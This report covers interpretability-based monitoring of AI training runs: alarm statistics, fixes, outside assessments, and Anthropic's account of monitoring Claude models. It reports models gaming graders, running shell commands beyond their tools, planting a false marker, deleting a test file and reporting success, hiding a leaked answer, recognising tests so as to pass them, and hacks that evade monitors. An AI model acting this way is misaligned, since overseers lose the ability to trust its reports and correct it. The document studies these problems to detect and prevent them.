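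Retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce different features even when the model has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one across each pair to maximize total similarity, and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller one on Pythia-160M.

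If a team trained a new dictionary of that size on Llama at each checkpoint, about 92,000 features could seem to have vanished and as many new ones to have appeared, even if the model had not changed. Many of the unmatched features have clear meanings, and one dictionary finds some that another misses. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Top-k autoencoders were less consistent than the older kind trained with a penalty on feature activity. Before reporting new features, a team should train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and count how many features in one have no match in the other.

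Very large activations make the problem worst among the features that look most important. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. This effect also made one version of effective rank useless for Qwen3-0.6B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked the features of GPT-2 by how much the model's loss rose when each one was removed. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

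This happens because a dictionary can represent the dominant direction in many ways. Take the activation (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) reproduces it with an activity of 10. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also reproduce it, with an activity of 6.25 each, because their second entries cancel. A top-k autoencoder limits only how many features are active, so if both versions fit within the limit, its training objective doesn't favour either, and the seed determines which one it learns. Removing one feature of such a pair does a lot of damage because the other's second entry no longer cancels, so the pair ranks as important. A penalty on activity favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that matched rose from 6% to 95%.

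The same direction also inflates the usual quality score. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the content is. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove that direction from the activations before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that matched between seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Over the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement between seeds has some other cause.

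Applying a single dictionary to every checkpoint avoids the need for matching. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained theirs on the GPT-4o base model and used it unchanged on the post-trained versions, where it still picked out the toxic persona feature. The numbering stays the same, but a concept the model learns only later may have no feature. The dictionary may also fit poorly when the checkpoints are far apart, especially if one of them is very early. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in three Pythia models, the weights that turn the last activation into token scores reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, around 1% of the way through training. Activations may change on a different schedule. Recording the reconstruction error at each checkpoint, with the dominant direction left out, would show when a dictionary no longer fits.

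The alternative is to train one dictionary on several checkpoints, as a crosscoder does. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 400 million tokens with three random seeds. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. For each of four models, He and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to the token-score weights of 32 checkpoints, and it explained 81% to 92% of the variance in those weights. Because each dictionary has separate matrices for every checkpoint, the dictionary for Pythia-160M has about 1.2 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the model.

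The choice of checkpoints also affects what such a dictionary seems to show. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When they left out checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Even if a feature keeps its number and direction, its role in the model can change, since Anthropic has found that features changed their causal effects during training.

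During the run, a crosscoder would need retraining for every new checkpoint. It is more practical to use a fixed dictionary from the start of the current stage, along with a labelled probe for any trait the team already wants to track.

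## Setting alarm thresholds and acting on an alarm

A probe only produces a score, even when it still fits the current checkpoint. The team has to choose the score at which someone investigates, and decide what to do if the problem is real. Both choices are difficult mainly because real problems are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a run has produced a million ordinary transcripts and 100 in which the model did something bad. For each feature it monitors, the team sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary transcripts. (Anthropic has used a percentile rule too.) By definition, 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed the threshold, so each feature flags 10,000 of them. If a feature also catches 90 of the 100 bad ones, only 90 of its 10,090 flags are real, or 0.9%. In general,

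share of flags that are real = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of transcripts that are bad, c is the share of bad ones the monitor catches, and f is its false alarm rate. Catching all 100 bad transcripts would raise the result only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false alarm rate would nearly double it. Adding features makes the flood worse. With 50 features whose false alarms were independent, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

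A large run can produce far more than a million transcripts. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, the reinforcement learning of one recent model, Beam, took four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. At a 1% false alarm rate, a single feature would flag over 35,000 of them a day, and spending one minute reading each would take about 600 hours.

Alarms on checkpoints are easier to handle because there are far fewer checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues measured a 2% false alarm rate for their seven-trait alarm. At that rate, 1,000 harmless checkpoints produce about 20 false alarms. If the run also contains five bad checkpoints and the alarm catches them all, one alarm in five is real. The 2% is uncertain because it comes from five false alarms on 251 checkpoints. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.6%, or 7 to 46 false alarms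 per 1,000 harmless checkpoints.

Setting a stricter threshold also takes more harmless examples. For half of the flags in the transcript example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. A monitor that raises no alarms on 1,000 harmless transcripts could still have a rate of 0.3%, which is over 30 times too high. The team would need about 33,000 harmless transcripts without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.009%.

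### Ways to cut false alarms, and what they cost

The table applies several rules to the same million ordinary transcripts and 100 bad ones. The catch rates are assumptions.

| Rule | Ordinary transcripts flagged | Bad transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 99th percentile | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| One feature, 99.99th percentile | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| Two signals must agree, with unrelated false alarms | 100 | 81 | 45% |
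| Two signals must agree, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 1,000 | 81 | 7.5% |
| One feature, then a second reader who rejects 95% of ordinary transcripts and keeps 90% of bad ones | 500 | 81 | 14% |

Requiring two signals to agree works best when they make different mistakes. Two probes fitted on the same examples probably make similar mistakes, because a transcript that merely discusses cheating can set off both. A probe and a monitor that reads the text are a better pair. But if both must raise an alarm, the team misses every hack that the model's reasoning does not mention, which are the cases where it most needs internal inspection. One compromise is to let a very high probe score raise the alarm alone and require agreement only for moderate scores.

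For checkpoints, the simplest rule is to wait for two alarms in a row. This would cut the 20 false alarms to 0.4 if false alarms at neighbouring checkpoints were independent, but they probably aren't, since the prompts are the same and the weights have hardly changed. If another false alarm follows 30% of the time, about six remain. The rule also delays detection, by an amount that depends on how reliably the alarm fires once the problem exists. If it fires at 90% of checkpoints, the rule adds an average of 1.2 checkpoints to the wait, but at 50% it adds four. The seven-trait alarm had a median lead of zero, so with this rule it would usually go off after the behavioural test had found the problem.

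Clustering reduces how much a team has to read without discarding any flags. Rosu and Wang (2026) sorted 81,000 transcripts this way in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. A small language model summarised each transcript in a paragraph, software grouped similar summaries, and the groups were then merged into 14 types. A team could sort 10,000 flags into 200 groups of about 50 and read five from each. If the 90 real cases all exploit the same faulty test, they will probably fall into a few groups, and a reader will notice them. If they are spread evenly across the groups, the reader will see only about nine of them.

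Counting flags by environment, meaning a task together with its scorer, is simpler still. An environment with 1,000 attempts should get about 10 flags by chance, so 40 would stand out. The method is weaker when each environment has few attempts. Lambert estimates that agent training now uses about a million environments. With 100 attempts in each, around 3,400 would get five or more flags by chance.

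The second reader is usually another language model, which can also make mistakes. Rosu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to fabricate alarming ones. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model was more robust, but they still had to include harmless models in the training to keep false positives low. A team can test its own second reader by mixing in transcripts that no monitor flagged and counting how many it labels as bad.

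### From a closer look to stopping the run

A doubtful alarm can still justify a response that loses training time if missing a real problem would lose much more. Suppose that returning to an earlier checkpoint loses two days of training, while missing a real problem means redoing 30 days. Assuming that going back fixes the problem, it is worthwhile once the problem is more than about 7% likely. If one checkpoint alarm in five is real, every alarm justifies going back. But an hour of testing might show whether the problem is real, so it makes sense to test first.

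| Response | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Look closer, and save extra checkpoints and transcripts | an alarm that survives the filters above |
| Repair an environment or dataset | transcripts or behavioural tests confirm the problem, and the team has a likely cause |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | the model keeps the habit after the repair, or a numerical fault has damaged the weights |
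| Stop the run | the problem keeps coming back and nobody can find the cause, or the model is doing something dangerous |

When investigating an alarm, the team should check the probe first, because a probe that no longer fits the model is a common cause of odd readings. If the probe passes on the reference set, the team can test the model directly for the behaviour. To check whether particular data caused the alarm, it can continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the data and once without, and compare the readings.

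Deleting the bad examples from a dataset often fails to remove the trait. Many fine-tuning datasets consist of replies written by an existing model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The model was confused about the date and would resort to blackmail in a contrived test, and both traits came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the traits, while dropping the prompts did not. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) explains that a language model can often find the responsible documents when they plainly show the behaviour, but this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset. However, the paper reports a method that identified a trait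 planted in a test dataset without a prior description of it.

A repair can also change other traits. A research group trained a model towards and away from each of 24 tendencies, measured how the others shifted, and invited people to predict the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the real shifts, where the highest possible score was 0.85. After a repair, a team should therefore remeasure every trait it tracks.

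Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that taking away reward whenever the monitor fires, the obvious repair in reinforcement learning, can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. A monitor that works early in training can then stop detecting hacks later. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines the weight updates from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters and removes those parameters after training. This could prevent even hacks that the monitor misses, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

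Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense when a repair stops the behaviour but leaves the model ready to resume it, as happened with Beigi and colleagues' coding model. The checkpoint should be from before the internal reading rose, which may be earlier than the first bad behaviour. The team also has to remove the cause, or the model will probably learn the same habit again from the same data.

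Some events justify stopping a run without any statistics. If a model in training attacks an outside system, one confirmed transcript is enough to stop the run or at least cut off the model's access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The AI safety group Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

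### Tracing a trait to the training pressure behind it

To fix the right thing, a team has to know what made the trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this, trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that reinforcement learning puts on a trait, so that researchers can test competing explanations. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

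*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, s) / mean(w)

Here s is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies the attempt's probability, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of attempts mention the grader. If w averages 1.10 for those and 0.95 for the rest, the mean of w is 1.01, the covariance of s and w is 0.036, and the share of attempts that mention the grader rises by 3.6 points to 43.6%. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't reward mentions of the grader, as long as attempts that mention it tend to be better in other ways.

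In experiments on small language models, the equation tracked the trait closely throughout training. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. If no attempt showed the trait, it did not change, however strong its link to reward. The paper also covers traits defined on activations, so the equation could in principle apply to a probe's readings.

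Breaking the total change down by task can help locate a cause. The total is the sum of the changes in each kind of task, weighted by that task's share of training, which the training program sets. Suppose signs of concealment become 0.6 points more common overall. Coding tasks with one particular scorer make up 5% of the training and show a rise of 10 points, which contributes 0.5. All the other tasks together contribute only 0.1, so the scorer is probably the cause. The cause may still lie elsewhere, because training on one task changes model weights used for all of them, and pressure in one task can increase concealment in another.

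There may also be no single faulty scorer. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. A habit suited to one environment is reinforced only in that environment, whereas reasoning about reward can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking could therefore come to dominate even from a very low starting probability, provided the training was diverse enough. If real training works like this, a team could check every environment, find no faults, and still end up with a reward-seeking model.

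### Many reasonable fixes can hide a problem

In July 2026, Apollo Research argued that repeated repairs can become a form of training against the warning signs, even if each repair is reasonable. Suppose a team keeps a fix whenever the alarm stops afterwards. Of the fixes it tries, 50% remove the problem, 20% only stop the alarm from detecting it, and 30% do nothing. The team discards the fixes that do nothing, so two in seven of those it keeps only hide the problem. Once the team has kept a fix for each of five separate problems, the chance that at least one problem remains undetected is about 81%.

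Apollo is most worried about signals that developers avoid training on directly, such as the model's written reasoning. If a team repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by fine-tuning on examples with nicer-looking reasoning, this becomes hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning itself. The same argument applies to probes and features. One precaution is to reserve a monitor that the team never uses to choose which fixes to keep, so that it remains an independent check.

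### The case for outside assessments of a training run

Developers have little incentive to admit how many such fixes a model has been through, which is one reason Apollo wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo thinks scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end. A model that is new to gaming its training would probably have to write out its reasoning about how to do so. Later it may no longer need to, and pressure for shorter reasoning would encourage it to omit those steps. Apollo sees a possible precedent in GPT-5.6. On one of Apollo's test suites, it mentions that it is being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because it recognises the tests so easily that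 it doesn't need to reason about them.

| Assessment | What the outsiders receive | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | answers from intermediate checkpoints, or direct access to them | signs of scheming that later training removes or hides |
| Data inspections | fine-tuning data, environments, scorers and training transcripts | whether the model behaved this way in training and was rewarded for it |
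| Process reviews | a log of what the team noticed and what it changed in response | how much pressure repeated fixes put on the warning signs |

Checkpoint tests could begin immediately, since a developer can run an outsider's tests on its own machines and send back the transcripts. Direct access is more useful because outsiders can follow up on a surprising answer. For data inspections, Apollo suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. This work doesn't have to delay a release, because it can happen while the model trains.

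Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. Details of an algorithm may fit in a few sentences, and an assessor who has read them can't forget them. Process reviews are easier in this respect, because the developer can redact the log.

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first round of assessments. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will use internal inspection to help OpenAI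 monitor and debug training. Apollo will receive checkpoints and records of training interventions, which is part of what it proposed in July. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and will study, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.

The agreements also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and that Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports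 that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

The science is also immature. Apollo concedes that nobody has seen a scheming model arise in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. One of the few methods designed for checkpoints comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo and OpenAI. They took checkpoints from different points in a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what the grader wants and what some other authority wants, then tested which of the two the model followed. Later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect. Olmo may not have become a reward seeker, but an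 assessor who got a negative result on an unfamiliar model would not yet know how to interpret it.

Developers also understand their own runs better than any outside assessor could. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lets developers choose when outside assessors come in and how deeply they look. Employees have told Apollo that bad behaviour usually has a local cause, such as poor fine-tuning data or a broken scorer. They may be right, though Apollo suspects that time pressure gives teams an incentive to reach that conclusion. Apollo has its own interest, since it plans to carry out such assessments. It accepts that developers are better at finding faults that hold back performance, and bases its argument for outside assessment on problems they have less reason to look for. If a model performs well and hides its intentions,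 the people preparing it for release may have no commercial reason to investigate.

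## What AI developers have reported from their own runs

Outside assessors are only starting to get access to training runs, so the public record is mostly what developers choose to disclose about their own models. Anthropic has published the most about internal inspection. Many of its readings come from audits of finished or nearly finished models, which researchers use to decide how far to trust a model. Others come from monitoring during training, when the team can still change the run in response.

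### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The model may state this in its reply or its written reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its activations. Evaluation awareness can make alignment tests useless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes how this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on the new model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising the tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

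Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations while the model responded. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. That is probably closer to the rate outside a test, but it isn't exact, because the subtraction removed only part of the evaluation awareness and steering can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to the direction's label.

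Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 also compares checkpoints from different points in training and reports that features related to evaluation awareness grew from earlier to later checkpoints. A team that plots such features beside its alignment scores and sees both rise has reason to distrust the scores before the model is finished. But Anthropic published this comparison as part of its assessment for release, so it helped explain a suspicious result rather than raising an alarm during the run.

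### The monitoring pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public account of internal inspection during a developer's own training is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The main instrument was a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic trained it on a checkpoint from post-training, using activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. The monitoring then worked as follows:

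1. The researchers chose a list of concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. For each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples, which the researchers used to find the matching features. They also added features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.
3. At intervals during post-training, they took a sample of transcripts and recorded the highest value each feature reached anywhere in each one.
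4. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
5. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

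Using a feature's highest value in a transcript helps catch misbehaviour that takes up only a few tokens, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long transcripts. If a feature exceeds its threshold by chance on one harmless token in 500,000, it will flag about 1% of harmless transcripts with 5,000 tokens, but 9.5% of those with 50,000. If the model's attempts grow longer during training, as they often do in reinforcement learning, the number of flags can rise even though the behaviour hasn't changed. A team that copies the method should calibrate it on transcripts similar in length to those it will monitor. Anthropic does not describe its calibration set.

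Sampling also limits what the pipeline can find. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a particular kind of misbehaviour, a sample of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of including one. That chance would be acceptable for a habit that is spreading, because later samples would contain more cases, but it is less suitable for a rare and very serious action that a team would want to catch the first time.

Using one autoencoder throughout post-training carries the same risk of poor fit as using any fixed dictionary. In describing the method, Anthropic doesn't report how well the autoencoder fitted at different points in training.

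### Three episodes the pipeline flagged

Anthropic gives three examples from what it says were many more.

In the first, the model searched the file system for files related to how its task was scored. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search, and the model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria.

The second began with a task in a web browser. The model concluded that it could not complete the task with the tools it had, and looked for a way to run shell commands, which control the computer directly. It ran them through the application finder. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it considered and carried out this plan.

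In the third, the task required deleting some files, but the tool for doing so was missing because of a bug in the training environment. The model emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the attempt could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as wrong. The model could then learn to ignore other instructions too, just as training on narrow bad examples causes emergent misalignment.

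The third example is the strongest evidence for reading activations. Emptying a file you can't delete looks like a sensible workaround, so someone reading only the text might not have questioned it. Reading this transcript exposed a broken environment, which a team can repair. A simpler check that every environment provides the tools its task needs might have found the same bug. In the other two examples, the transcript showed the model's commands, and a language model reading the text could probably have flagged them. Anthropic does not report whether its text-based monitoring did.

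Feature labels can be inaccurate, so a "guilt and shame" feature that activates during a file-handling task does not establish that the model judged its own action to be wrong.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training issues that the pipeline had revealed, though it doesn't link a particular fix to any of the three episodes. It never used the features as a direct training signal, which avoids rewarding the model for suppressing them, but the indirect pressure that Apollo Research describes remains possible. The episodes don't show that this run went worse than earlier ones, because Anthropic had never applied the method at this scale and expects that most of the issues are not unique to Mythos Preview.

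### Unstated reasoning about graders

Anthropic used a second instrument, the activation verbalizer, on some training transcripts. It describes an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in detail. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original, so the verbalizer learns to include information that helps the reconstructor.

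This objective doesn't require the text to be accurate, and the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. Anthropic therefore gives little weight to a single description. It regards a concept as well supported if the concept appears consistently in the descriptions, especially at several different tokens.

In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to True and never used it. The verbalizer's output described this as a marker meant for potential checkers and mentioned what the grader probably examined, although the model's own text contained no reasoning about grading.

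In another, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. When its solution broke a sixth test, the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. However, the task instructions said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some trace of this in the activations is to be expected.

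The two instruments gave different results for the second transcript. The sparse autoencoder had an active feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. If so, a pipeline built on that autoencoder might have flagged the transcript for rule-breaking but could not have flagged it for unstated reasoning about grading.

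Both tricks left visible evidence, a false marker in one case and a missing file in the other. Internal inspection mainly helped in assessing the model's motive. Anthropic did not test whether the unstated reasoning affected what the model did, for instance by suppressing it and rerunning the tasks.

### What changed between the pretrained and the finished model

To find out whether post-training had caused the bad actions, Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved and cut them off just before the action. It then had both the pretrained model and the final model continue from that point. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common.

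This comparison probably overstates the increases, because it used only transcripts in which a post-trained model had already done something wrong. It left out cases in which only the pretrained model would have misbehaved. Anthropic points out that the comparison could also understate them, because a transcript may already be subtly misaligned before the cut and the pretrained model may simply continue in the same manner.

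Anthropic then tried to explain the changes through particular features, with little success. A feature's causal effect, measured by strengthening or weakening the feature and observing the model, often changed between checkpoints during post-training. Anthropic also found no clear relationship between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activity had shifted.

In some cases the researchers used a much simpler method. They searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and found examples that had reinforced something very similar. A developer who sees a new behaviour during a run should probably try this early, since it takes little effort and identifies the data to remove. It works less well when the examples behind a trait are spread thinly over the dataset and share no particular wording.

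One steering experiment shows that a feature's level can be misleading. In a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign some code and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening it made the model stay with ordinary methods. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In other situations, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and only strong strengthening suppressed it. If this feature rose between two checkpoints, a team could not tell from the reading alone whether to expect more credential theft or more refusals.

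Emotion vectors are directions built from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. In tests on an earlier version of the model, adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation in similar transcripts. The training monitor's list of concepts included distress, but calm seems to be the warning sign for this type of misbehaviour.

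### Audits of Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used the verbalizer to learn how often Mythos Preview recognised audit conversations as tests. In these conversations, another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then examined the activation just before each of Mythos Preview's replies.

| Reading | Share of turns in the audit |
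|---|---|
| No evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, mostly unstated | 7.6% |

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its employees' work with Claude Code. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%, showed evaluation awareness, so the verbalizer does not describe every conversation as a test. But ordinary coding is much less dramatic than a scenario about shutting the model down, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real high-stakes situations.

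The result also depends on the instrument. Anthropic built a separate probe from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test, and the probe's readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident when both strongly indicated awareness. In one such case, a user of a fictional credit union hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis resources and reasoned about the user as a real person, while the verbalizer's output described a safety test.

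To see whether awareness made the model behave better, the researchers suppressed three directions in an early version: one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation, roughly the most they could without garbling the output. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with harmful requests. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Random directions had smaller or negligible effects. Even with the three directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 without steering.

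This is more reassuring than the result for Sonnet 4.5, whose apparently perfect score depended on recognising the tests. Evaluation awareness may still matter, though, because a weak intervention may leave much of it in place.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic had already used natural-language readings in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the readings revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with this tool did better than the baselines.

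Anthropic used white-box probing again for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, puts the white-box analyses in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment. A separate chapter reviews training data, with parts on reward hacking and on grader awareness that the model states in words. This arrangement suggests that the main published use of internal inspection had become checking the alignment assessment. The white-box part is about four pages long, compared with more than 30 for Mythos Preview. That may reflect what Anthropic chose to publish, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had cut back its monitoring.

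According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a reason to want internal readings.

Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, using a new scale. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the scale in detail.

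| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview. That figure counted individual turns, while a transcript can contain many turns and scores highly if awareness shaped even one choice. The tools and criteria also changed. Within the new series, the rise from 36% to 43% is more than two standard errors if each figure comes from 500 independent transcripts, but only about one if each comes from 100.

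cheema's main objection is that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice leaves open whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse, and by how much. Suppressing the relevant directions and repeating the audit, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a more direct way to find out.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

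On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that the model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

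Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on training runs. The first is that reading a model's outputs and reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly, and to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, during both training and use.

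The second is the growing need to investigate incidents, which often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted. The Mythos Preview card describes one such incident. The model had been told not to open the database records that contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

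The model's written reasoning clearly showed the cover-up, but not whether the search itself had been an accident. Anthropic found no concerning features active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This is limited evidence that the search was accidental, because the same autoencoder apparently had no feature for grader awareness and may have lacked other relevant features.

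### OpenAI

OpenAI found its toxic persona feature in experiments with models it had deliberately fine-tuned to produce misalignment, not during a production run. For its own reinforcement learning, it has published more about monitoring written reasoning than about internal inspection. OpenAI also uses activation probes on the traffic of its internal agents, but this monitors models in use rather than in training.

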